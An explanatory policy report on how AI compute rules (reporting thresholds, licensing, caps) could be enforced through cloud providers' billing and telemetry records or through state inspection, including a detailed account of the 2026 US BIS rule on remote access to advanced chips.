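# Enforcing AI compute rules through cloud providers or by direct state inspection

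## What are AI compute rules, and who can enforce them?

AI compute rules are laws, regulations or treaty terms that govern the computing power used for AI models. A rule might require a company to report a large training run, get a license before using certain chips, or stay below a fixed limit on computing power. The authority is the government or international body that sets the rule and is responsible for enforcing it. It can send its own officials to check compliance, or leave part of the checking to other organizations, most obviously the companies that rent out the computers.

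### Compute, chips and data centers

Compute is short for computing power. For AI models, it is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, the phase in which a model learns from data. Engineers call these floating-point operations, or FLOP. Legislators write the totals as powers of ten, such as 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) or 10^26 (ten times as much). Running a finished model also takes compute, but the best-known thresholds count only training.

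Developers, the companies that train or deploy AI models, keep buying more compute because more compute has fairly predictably produced better models. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimate in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Training at this scale takes tens of thousands of AI chips, processors specialized for the arithmetic AI models use. The chips sit together in data centers that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. Data centers are so expensive to build that many developers rent capacity from cloud providers, companies that own or operate data centers and sell access to them.

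Other developers use in-house compute, meaning data centers they own or control, so no independent provider stands between them and the authority. In practice, renting and owning are hard to separate. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) observe in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the most advanced AI research takes place inside the largest data center operators or in close partnership with them, as with OpenAI and Microsoft. They would therefore treat a company's internal computing division as a provider too, so that a developer could not escape a rule by calling its usage internal. This would close the loophole in the rules, but the company would be reporting on itself.

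Heim and colleagues give practical reasons for regulating compute, even though the worry is about what models can do. Chips are physical goods, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. A large training run is hard to hide because it fills buildings and draws a lot of electricity. A government can keep chips away from a particular buyer, and chips and their use can be counted. Very few companies design advanced chips, make them, or build the machines that make them, so a rule aimed at those companies reaches most of the supply.

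The same article describes two limits of this approach. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4-class models needed. A threshold low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. Compute rules work best where the risk comes from a few very large training runs.

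### Reporting, licensing and limits

The EU's AI Act has a reporting rule for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities", according to the consolidated text of July 2026 reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*. This presumption classes it as a model with systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. (The Act calls the developer the model's "provider", which does not mean a cloud provider.) Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

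The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) move that moment earlier. Developers allocate compute before a large training run begins, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total at that stage and notify if the estimate crosses the threshold. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold should keep tracking its compute use during training. The notification requires little more than a compute figure, to two significant digits, and a description of how the developer arrived at it. The threshold may change, since the Commission says it is under review.

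The United States had a reporting rule with a threshold ten times higher until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, more than any developer had then used. Companies also had to report clusters of chips capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with network links above 100 gigabits per second, as Ansari (2026) recounts in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A cluster of that speed, working at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they do not reach the maximum.

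Reporting rules allow an activity but require information about it, while licensing rules forbid it until the authority gives permission. The current American example of licensing concerns remote access, which means using chips in another company's data center, typically by renting them, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule due to take effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a license when advanced chips subject to US controls are destined for a data center that gives a company based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a rating of chip capacity in US export law.

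Treaty proposals go further and set limits that no license can lift. Ansari describes one by Ramiah and colleagues, the "Global Compute Pause Button", which combines a cap on operations with licenses for chips and a registry of who holds them. Another, by Belfield, includes an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Some proposals would have the chip itself halt when it reaches the cap, but nobody has yet shown a working prototype, so for now organizations and people would have to enforce any limit.

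The harm from discovering a violation late depends on the kind of rule. If an authority learns after a month that a developer failed to report a run, it can still demand the report, though with a month's delay. But if the developer broke a cap, the model that the cap was supposed to prevent already exists by then.

### Four tasks in enforcement

Enforcing any AI compute rule involves four tasks. The first is to learn that a particular company is planning or carrying out a run large enough for the rule to apply. The second is to detect a breach, such as a missing notification or a false figure. The third is to prove the breach with evidence good enough to survive a challenge from the company and its lawyers. The last is to stop the breach or punish it.

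Detecting a possible violation requires different evidence from proving one. An outside observer can notice that a large cluster is drawing a great deal of power for weeks at a time, but Ansari points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling. A high reading might therefore justify a letter or a visit, but it would hardly justify a fine.

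Different organizations can do the four tasks. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some travelers, while the state investigates and prosecutes. Heim and colleagues use this comparison to support a similar division for compute. Cloud providers would record how much compute each customer used, verify what customers claim, and in some cases cut off customers that break the rules. (They would also help secure the models against theft, a separate matter.) The records would help with the first three tasks and cutoffs with the fourth, but a public body would still have to impose any fines.

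The EU also divides the work, but differently. The developer performs the first task by notifying the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold. If it doesn't, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, which gives outside experts a part in detection. A developer that admits crossing the threshold but denies that its model is dangerous must supply the evidence. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to notify. The weak point is verifying the compute figure, because it comes from the developer. Ansari finds no independent technical means of checking reported compute in the EU, in the American order while it lasted, or in the United Kingdom, where developers submit models for testing voluntarily.

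### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

In the usual model of regulation, a regulator makes rules for a target. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds a third party between them, an intermediary, which it defines as any actor that works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does. For compute rules, the authority is the regulator, the developer is the target, and an intermediary is a separate body that carries out part of the enforcement.

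The definition is deliberately broad. An intermediary can be a campaign group, a government agency or a private company, such as a cloud provider or chip supplier. A national regulator is also an intermediary when it enforces the rules of a higher authority, such as the EU or a treaty organization. Intermediaries can also form chains. For example, an international authority might rely on a national regulator, which in turn relies on a cloud provider's records. Officials whom the authority appoints, pays and can dismiss are its own staff rather than intermediaries, so their work is direct inspection.

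Abbott and colleagues think regulators turn to intermediaries mainly for capacities they lack themselves. These include operational capacities, above all access to the target, as well as expertise, independence, and legitimacy with those the rule affects. A cloud provider has both access and expertise, since it houses the developer's chips and its engineers keep them running. Its independence is more doubtful because it relies on its customers' fees. In Abbott and colleagues' model, independence is a matter of degree, and an intermediary that depends on the target for income is less independent than its legal status suggests. The problem is worse with in-house compute, because the intermediary and the target are the same company.

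### A running example

Suppose a developer must notify the authority before starting any training run above 10^26 operations. The closest existing rule is the EU's, which has a different threshold and applies to developers that place models on the EU market. The example rule covers the run regardless of what the developer later does with the model. The EU also gives developers two weeks to notify once they know they have met or will meet the threshold, while under the example rule, starting a run without notice is already a breach.

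The authority could enforce this rule through four channels. The developer would give the authority an estimate of the planned compute before the run starts, which the authority would largely take on trust. A cloud provider would add up the capacity the developer has reserved and used, and tell the authority if the total seemed likely to exceed the threshold. A national body would collect notifications from developers in its territory, follow up the doubtful ones under national law, and pass its findings up to the authority. The authority's own inspectors would visit the developer or the data center and check whether the records there match what the developer declared.

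If an honest developer rents all its compute from one provider, all the channels should produce about the same number. But suppose another developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, divides it equally between two cloud providers and sends no notice. Each provider sees only 6 × 10^25 operations, so it has nothing to report under a rule that covers only runs above 10^26. An inspector at either site could confirm that the provider's records were accurate and still miss the breach. To find it, the authority would have to obtain both sets of records, work out that they belong to the same customer and training run, and add them together.

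## What can a cloud provider see and do?

A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips, how many chips each customer has, and for how long, but it normally does not know what the customer's programs do. In their 2024 proposal, Heim and colleagues argue that the provider's billing and maintenance systems already contain much of the information an authority needs to apply a compute threshold, so enforcement need not begin with access to anyone's code.

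### Four capacities

Under the proposal, providers would secure developers' models and data, keep records, verify customers' identities and declarations, and enforce rules by restricting or withdrawing access. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible because providers already do both. Ordinary data center security can probably stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers. A provider can check a customer's identity, estimate how much computing the customer uses, and probably tell large training runs from other large jobs. It cannot currently check finer details, such as which data a model was trained on, without looking at the customer's code or data.

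Enforcement depends partly on whether a provider only keeps records or also verifies them. Suppose the developer in the running example rents all its compute from one provider and sends the authority no notice. A provider that only keeps records would hold evidence of the breach without noticing it, and the authority would need some other reason to ask for it. A provider that verifies records would compare the developer's usage with its declarations and could alert the authority itself. Heim and colleagues would use both arrangements. Providers would release most records only on a lawful request, but the authority could require them to report very large training runs unprompted. Spot checks might be enough for less risky activities, with continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

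### What the provider's records contain

Heim and colleagues sort the available data into five classes. They drew on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Class of data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Names, billing addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is |
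| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Amount of compute, likely kind of job |
| Cluster (a group of linked machines) | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | Amount of compute, kind of job |
| Node (a single machine) | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Amount of compute, kind of job |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No | All of the above on computing, plus details of the model |

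Billing data are the most dependable of these, since the provider generates them and a customer cannot use chips that the provider has not allocated. Customer data are weaker because they come largely from the customer, who may lie. For its biggest customers, a provider could borrow the "enhanced due diligence" of banks, which includes finding out who ultimately owns or controls a company. This is expensive per customer, but there are few customers of that size. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Department of Commerce, Heim and Egan (2023) counted fewer than a dozen organizations that trained models on anything like the scale of 10^26 operations. They also noted that a customer wanting more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, so the provider's staff would already know something about the project.

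Providers get cluster and node data from the systems they use to find faults and keep machines busy. How much they get depends on the service. Customers who rent "bare metal" control all the software on the machine, so the provider may be unable to see what happens inside it. The provider still runs the network and can measure power use.

Workload data are off limits to the provider mainly by agreement. Providers promise not to look at customers' code and data without permission, unless they need to do so to keep the cluster working or the law requires it. Heim and colleagues consider routine access to customers' code unacceptable, and they built their scheme around the other four classes of data.

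### Counting operations

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used or could have used. In its simplest form it is one multiplication:

operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the customer achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. The provider can tell from its bills how many chips the customer used and for how long, and can get the peak speed from the manufacturer's specifications. Utilization is the uncertain term, because it depends on the customer's software.

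A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days would need about 38,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, at 34% utilization. The H100's peak is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second for dense 16-bit arithmetic, in which numbers are stored in 16 bits and no calculations are skipped. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip would perform 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 7.8 × 10^6 operations, or about 2.6 × 10^21.

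Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000 chips for the same duration and utilization. They do not state the peak speed they assumed, but their figure implies about 6.3 × 10^14 operations per second, less than two-thirds of the dense 16-bit peak. They may instead have used the wrong duration, since a 60-day run would need about 57,000 chips. In the earlier submission, Heim and Egan calculated that 48,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 60 days at 40% utilization, which implies a peak close to 10^15 operations per second, consistent with the dense 16-bit peak.

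Two providers could use the same formula in good faith and report compute totals for identical usage that differ by more than half. To prevent this, an authority would have to specify which peak speed to use for each type of chip and number format, and how to estimate utilization.

A provider that doesn't know a customer's utilization can still calculate an upper limit on the customer's computation by assuming 100%. At that rate, about 13,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. The provider can therefore clear any customer that has used fewer H100s than that over the period, at least for 16-bit arithmetic, without knowing anything about its work. A customer with 38,000 chips is harder to clear, because it may have trained one reportable model, trained several smaller ones, or spent the 90 days answering users' questions. Heim and colleagues describe the total as a budget that the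 customer can divide as it likes.

Measurements can narrow the estimate. Chips have counters that record how many instructions they carry out, although reading them may require the manufacturer's software. Traffic in and out of a chip's memory gives another estimate. Power consumption is a cruder guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Even the best of these measurements gives only the total number of operations, some of which may be unrelated to the run in question. Still, the provider's count is useful even when the developer is honest. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they use in training.

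### A customer with several providers

Heim and colleagues recognize that a developer could split a run between providers, but they expect the problem to be manageable. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the compute used for existing models, a developer would have to spread the next model's training over more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and there may not be ten with enough chips. This argument is sound for runs far above the threshold, but not for the running example, where the run exceeds the threshold by only a fifth and two providers are enough.

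A lower reporting trigger would help detect a training run split between two providers. Heim and Egan suggest that providers set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Each half of the split run comes to 60%, so both providers would receive the first warning. A trigger based on capacity would also work. At 34% utilization, each half needs about 23,000 H100s for 90 days. At full utilization, those chips could perform 1.8 × 10^26 operations in that time, so each provider would see a customer that could have crossed the threshold using that provider's chips alone. However, a capacity trigger would also flag many customers who will never train anything reportable.

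Someone must then match the two warnings. Heim and Egan propose that providers exchange information about customers close to the threshold, possibly through private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The method works only if both providers record the same customer under the same identity, and customer data is the least reliable part of their records. Ansari rates billing records as deployable now but identity checks for large customers only as "near-term", because they require coordination between providers.

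### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means judging from technical records what kind of job a customer is running. It is possible because different jobs use the hardware differently. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, a 2026 paper on national computing capacity, describes training as tightly coupled work that is hard to move, and inference, the running of a finished model, as more widely distributed work that has to stay near its users.

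Heim and Egan list signs a provider could use to tell large training runs from inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange updates to the model at regular intervals, so traffic between them is heavy and follows a repeating pattern. Little data enters or leaves the cluster. Inference produces a steady flow of short messages to many users, which often dips at night when demand falls. It can also run on many small groups of chips that barely communicate with each other.

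Heim and colleagues outline a process that a provider could use to check for these signs routinely. The provider first lists which of its hardware configurations could train a frontier model efficiently. It then collects examples of known jobs on those configurations and uses them to set simple numerical limits or to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort jobs from labeled examples. Customers who want one of these configurations must pass an identity check and declare how they will use it. The provider runs the classifier on the actual job and makes inquiries if the result disagrees with the declaration or the classifier is unsure.

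Heim and colleagues cite research in which classifiers reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model architectures. The classifiers were trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of technical records from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Heim and colleagues doubt that the result would carry over to a commercial data center. Researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and they tested only a few hardware configurations and sizes. A 5% error rate may also be too high when each error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

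In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once per second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The classifier was 98.2% accurate at separating training from other work. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work, with no access to code or data. It was also more than 99% accurate on chip models that were not in its training data, which weakens the objection about hardware. But Rahman and Tajdari, too, ran the jobs themselves, on at most eight chips at once, and nobody has shown that the accuracy holds on a cluster of 38,000. Detection was also less reliable when they disguised training as other work, though it improved for most disguises once the classifier had seen similar ones.

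The readings are only as trustworthy as the company that operates the machine, which is why Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured from outside in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, on models their classifier had not seen. A cloud provider has no obvious need for such a probe, because it operates the machines it rents out. But when a developer runs its own machines, it controls the software that reports the readings. An outside probe would avoid relying on that software, though Gargiulo and Kulp expect it to need physical access and probably a continuous official presence on site.

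### Why an accurate classifier raises many false alarms

If providers run 10,000 large jobs in a year and 20 of them are reportable training runs, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time in each direction would flag 19 of the 20 and miss one. It would also flag 5% of the other 9,980 jobs, or 499. The authority would receive 518 alarms, of which about one in 27 would be real.

The trouble comes from the rarity of reportable runs, so better accuracy helps only slowly. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the classifier would flag practically all 20 reportable runs, along with about 305 others. One alarm in 16 would then be real. (Their rates apply to 30-second windows, and a provider could combine many windows from a run that lasts for months. This would remove random errors, but it would not help with an unusual job that resembles training the whole time.)

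Compute accounting does more to solve the problem than a better classifier would. Suppose the provider first discards every job that could not have reached 10^26 operations with the chips allocated to it, leaving 100 jobs, including all 20 reportable ones. With a 5% error rate, the classifier then raises 19 true alarms and four false ones, and an official could follow up on all 23 by phone. The figure of 100 is invented, but Heim and colleagues do recommend filtering by scale before determining what the remaining jobs are.

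A provider can also adjust how readily its classifier raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms in order to miss less of it, while a provider would rather not flag legitimate customers. If the regulator leaves the setting to the provider, it should expect one that raises fewer alarms. This calculation doesn't cover what incentive a provider would have to report its customers at all.

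Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's electric current during the work its operator had declared, then looked for departures from those recordings, rather than teaching a program to recognize training. In the test, this method detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The method fits well with the declarations that Heim and colleagues would collect. But the test used one chip and a very small model. If 38,000 chips each had a separate monitor with that false alarm rate, they would produce more than 4,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine readings across the cluster. It would also need complete and honest recordings of the declared work. When a recording left out one kind of permitted work, the monitor flagged that work as suspicious almost all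 the time.

### Reinforcement learning, heavy inference and training across sites

These methods suit the training that dominated when Heim and colleagues wrote, which was one long run in one place on a huge dataset. Developers now also put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from scores given to them. Producing the answers is inference, so part of the training job looks like the work that a classifier should ignore. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, reinforcement learning also needs fewer updates between devices, so the chips exchange less and the training is easier to spread over several places. Both changes would weaken the signs on Heim and Egan's list, but it is unknown by how much. Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2% doesn't show the size of the effect, because their breakdown of training runs has no category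 for reinforcement learning.

When a customer spreads training across several data centers owned by one provider, the provider can add up the usage, which Heim and colleagues regard as relatively straightforward. If the data centers belong to different providers, each provider has records of only its own share, and Ansari notes that classification also becomes less accurate. The worst case would be a form of training that needs so little communication between sites that each site's share looks like an ordinary medium-sized job. The bills would still show the chip-hours used at every site, so compute accounting would still work better than classification, provided that someone added up the bills.

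A customer's total compute is a less reliable guide to its training compute when it also runs a lot of inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported ratio of about one unit of training compute to four units of inference, and predicts that inference's share will grow. At that ratio, a customer that used 10^26 operations for training would use 5 × 10^26 in total. A provider that treated the total as training would overstate training fivefold. To avoid that error, it would have to rely more on classification, the less certain of the two methods.

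A deeper difficulty is that inference can substitute for training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold might become as capable as one above it if its users give it enough compute while it works on an answer. In early 2025, the main limit was that many techniques for using this extra compute stopped improving results after a point. The paper considers a second, lower threshold, for example 10^24 operations, for models whose later training equips them to benefit from heavy inference. By the formula above, 10^24 operations take only about 380 H100s for 90 days. Filtering by scale would then lose most of its value, because that is below the size at which customers had to negotiate with a provider in 2023, and a provider cannot tell from its bills whether a model has had such training.

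Regulating inference compute directly would also be awkward. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) observes that it is often unclear what counts as a single run of inference, because a later run can use results that an earlier one stored. Systems that continue to learn while in use also blur the line between inference and training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, concludes that commercial platforms already offer many suitable tools, but that these tools cover capable and uncooperative users poorly. The provider's records remain a good first filter for a rule about very large training runs, but they are a much poorer basis for a rule about what a model can do.

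### What stays hidden, and how a customer might prove it

A cloud provider cannot tell from its ordinary records what a model has learned, because training a harmless translation model uses the same kinds of operations as training a dangerous biological one. The provider also cannot see whether the training data included genetic sequences, whether the developer ran a required safety test, or how the finished model behaves. Some rules depend on these facts. Executive Order 14110, for instance, had specific reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a provider could not have identified those models from its bills.

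Confidential computing might narrow this gap. It runs code in a protected area of a processor, called a "trusted execution environment", that hides the code and data even from the machine's owner. The processor can also issue a signed statement about what ran there. A customer could use this statement to show the provider, or the authority directly, that it had run a particular safety test or had not used a particular dataset, without revealing the model or the data to either. Nvidia's H100 and recent data center processors from AMD and Intel have this feature.

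Heim and colleagues treat this as a promising line of research. Developers of the technique have not fully validated it in commercial use, and proving facts about a training run, the part that matters most for compute rules, is the least explored. One published method for verifying training data requires the AI developer to share sensitive information with the verifier, which defeats much of the purpose. A proof about a training run would also cover only the machines on which it was made, so a customer that proved it had trained nothing above the threshold on one cluster could still have done so on another.

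The same technology can also reduce what a provider sees. Heim and Egan note that some providers design confidential services so that they cannot see their customers' activities. A technical barrier then protects the customer's code and data, rather than a contractual promise that a court could override. The provider's billing records would still show the chips used. An authority might respond by requiring proofs from customers that use these services for very large jobs.

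### Cutting off a customer

A cloud provider can stop a customer's work at any time, which is its great advantage over a chip seller. Heim and Egan write that no mechanism exists to influence or halt a chip's use after it has been exported, whereas a provider grants access only from moment to moment. The provider can close the whole account, refuse to start a job, stop one that is running, slow it down or reduce the number of chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that a rule could forbid providers to supply compute for a run above the threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

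Because of the timing, refusing service at the start works better than stopping a run partway. In the running example, suppose the developer rents 38,000 H100s from one provider and sends no notice. At 34% utilization, it reaches the threshold of 10^26 operations on day 90 and completes the planned 1.2 × 10^26 on day 108. The warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold arrive on days 45 and 72, but the developer has been in breach since the first day. If the rule were instead a cap of 10^26 operations, both warnings would come early enough for the provider to stop the run before the developer broke the rule.

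A cutoff interrupts training, or the service of a finished model, on one provider's machines. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, so a developer that has stored one elsewhere may be able to continue with another provider or on its own chips. A provider that cuts off a developer therefore needs a way to inform other providers. A cutoff also does not affect copies of a finished model that others have already downloaded, and it means little for in-house compute, where the developer would have to cut itself off.

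Closing an account may also shut down lawful services that run alongside the forbidden one. Stopping only a particular model would be more precise, but Heim and colleagues consider this currently impossible without seeing the customer's code or data, because the provider does not know which model is running. Wrongly idling 38,000 chips would cost about $4.6 million a day at the price of $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023. If only one alarm in 27, or even one in 16, is real, no provider could reasonably close accounts based on a classifier alone.

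Heim and colleagues want a public authority to define when a developer may lose access. Governments would have to open formal channels to providers, settle who makes the decision, and create a process for appeals and for restoring access after a developer has corrected the fault. A provider could limit the suspicious job while the authority investigates, much as a bank holds a transaction for review.

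## What do US rules now ask of chip suppliers and data centers?

The United States now regulates rented compute mainly through the companies that sell the chips. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier that sends advanced AI chips to a data center abroad has had to find out who rents them, because the supplier may need a license. This duty comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. An interim final rule takes effect at once, while the agency still collects comments.

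Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent them in third countries, and BIS wanted to close this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. Some of those chips probably went on to China, while Chinese customers used others remotely.

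Unlike the rule in the running example, this one limits who may use the chips, almost regardless of what they compute. It would do nothing about an American developer that secretly trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. But it is a detailed example of how a government can make private companies check one another's customers.

### The trigger of 12 million TPP

A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data center outside the United States if it knows the data center provides or will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

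Total processing performance, or TPP, rates a chip's maximum speed. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, and the factor of two counts both. The bit length is the number of bits in which the chip stores each number. Multiplying by it prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. The H100's 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion operations per second already counts both, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. National Law Review puts the figure at 15,832, so the trigger in H100s is:

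12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center would need only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 223 B300s, to exceed the limit on computing power. Because that limit is fixed, a restricted company can rent fewer chips as chips improve.

TPP measures processing speed, regardless of how long the chips run. At the 34% utilization assumed earlier, 758 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. Doing so in 90 days would take 38,000 chips, 50 times as many. The trigger therefore covers customers with far too few chips to train a model above that threshold in any useful time. It is also less than half the 26.9 million TPP that an earlier rule let a customer receive each year without a license, though that figure applied to chip shipments rather than access to chips.

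As WilmerHale read the rule, BIS adds up the access of all restricted companies at one data center, or across "linked data centers" that share resources and work as one. The link can be digital, so an operator cannot escape the rule by dividing one large cluster between buildings. But a restricted company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centers with different owners, for a total of 7,000 chips, without any data center passing the trigger. It probably could not train one model across all ten without linking them, but it could run separate copies of a finished model at each.

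The data center control does not apply if a data center provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. According to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), this exclusion does not cover systems that incorporate generative models. A data center cannot easily confirm from its ordinary records that a system qualifies, because recommender systems and generative models can run on the same chips.

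### Knowledge, questions and refusals

The license requirement depends on what the supplier knows. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot defend itself by saying it was never certain. BIS's standing guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, tells companies to first decide whether a transaction has "red flags", or warning signs.

Under the new rule, a supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge must obtain, and be able to give BIS, information about the data center's know-your-customer checks. Those checks must establish whether restricted persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. BIS included ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. It had taken a similar position on chip purchases in May 2026, when it confirmed that the existing license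 requirement covered restricted companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*.

In practice, a supplier has to ask a data center for the names of its larger customers, their ultimate parents and the capacity each one uses. The *Legal 500* article on cloud architecture suggests also asking who ultimately benefits from the computing and whether any customer resells access or trains models for someone else. It also suggests asking whether the data center shares work with other facilities and whether the use of chips already installed there has changed.

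If the data center can't or won't answer, the supplier has a red flag that creates a presumption of knowledge. The supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping, and if it can't, it must apply for a license or give up the sale. Without this presumption, a supplier would have good reason to ask as little as possible, because any answer could make it lose the sale.

The presumption works less well against false answers than against refusals. A supplier can easily recognize a refusal, but a front company with plausible ownership papers may satisfy both the data center and the supplier. The supplier sees the data center's records of its checks, which rely partly on what customers say about themselves. BIS can later ask whether the supplier's inquiries were adequate, but it would first need a reason to suspect that sale.

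### Duties after delivery

The rule continues to apply after delivery because a data center can change its customers long after it has bought its chips. A supplier that ships without a license must tell the recipient that any later use for restricted customers above the trigger requires permission from BIS. It must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. If the data center then takes on such customers, whoever possesses or is responsible for the chips must get a license, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Data centers that American companies operate abroad are not exempt.

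Data centers that already served restricted companies above the trigger had 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue doing so. BIS says it will consider applications case by case. It can also tell an individual company that particular shipments need a license, which lets it act on intelligence that the supplier does not have.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers chips sent to these countries more likely than most to be diverted to forbidden buyers. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review, each report is due by the first business day of the following month. It must list the parties and their ultimate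 parents, any additional end users, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

For these shipments, the reports give BIS almost a register of where the chips went, but they do not cover who rents the chips afterward. A US-owned data center in Malaysia could therefore appear correctly in every report and still exceed the trigger because of a customer it accepted later. The reports would help BIS choose which data centers to ask about by showing which ones had enough chips to matter.

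### Who checks whom

The duty to check moves from the supplier to the data center and then to the data center's customers. The Bureau regularly sees only part of this chain.

| Relationship | Who checks | What the checker needs to learn | What BIS can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier and data center | The supplier | Whether the data center serves restricted companies above the trigger, and how it checks its customers | License applications, the supplier's records, monthly reports on exempt shipments to the five countries |
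| Data center and customer | The data center | Who the customer is, who owns or controls it, and how much capacity it gets | Applications from data centers, and the information that suppliers collect |
| Customer and the customer's own customer | The customer, if the data center asks it | Whether it resells access to a restricted company or trains models for one | Mainly what companies higher in the chain have learned |

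The last relationship matters because a company can benefit from chips without renting them directly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also requires a license when a customer uses remote access to train or supply models that it provides to restricted companies. That customer might be an ordinary business in a country that raises no concern.

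Suppose a data center in Japan rents 500 H100s to the subsidiary of a Chinese company and 300 to a local startup. The subsidiary has access to about 7.9 million TPP, well below the trigger. But if the startup is using its chips to train a model for another Chinese company, its 4.7 million TPP count too. The total is then about 12.7 million, so the data center needs a license.

The data center's bills show both customers and how many chips each one rents, but not who the startup works for. The operator would have to ask, and might require an answer in its contracts. The supplier would then have to judge whether the operator had asked well enough. BIS would probably learn of the second Chinese company only if the startup disclosed it and both the operator and the supplier recognized that it mattered, or if BIS heard about it from another source.

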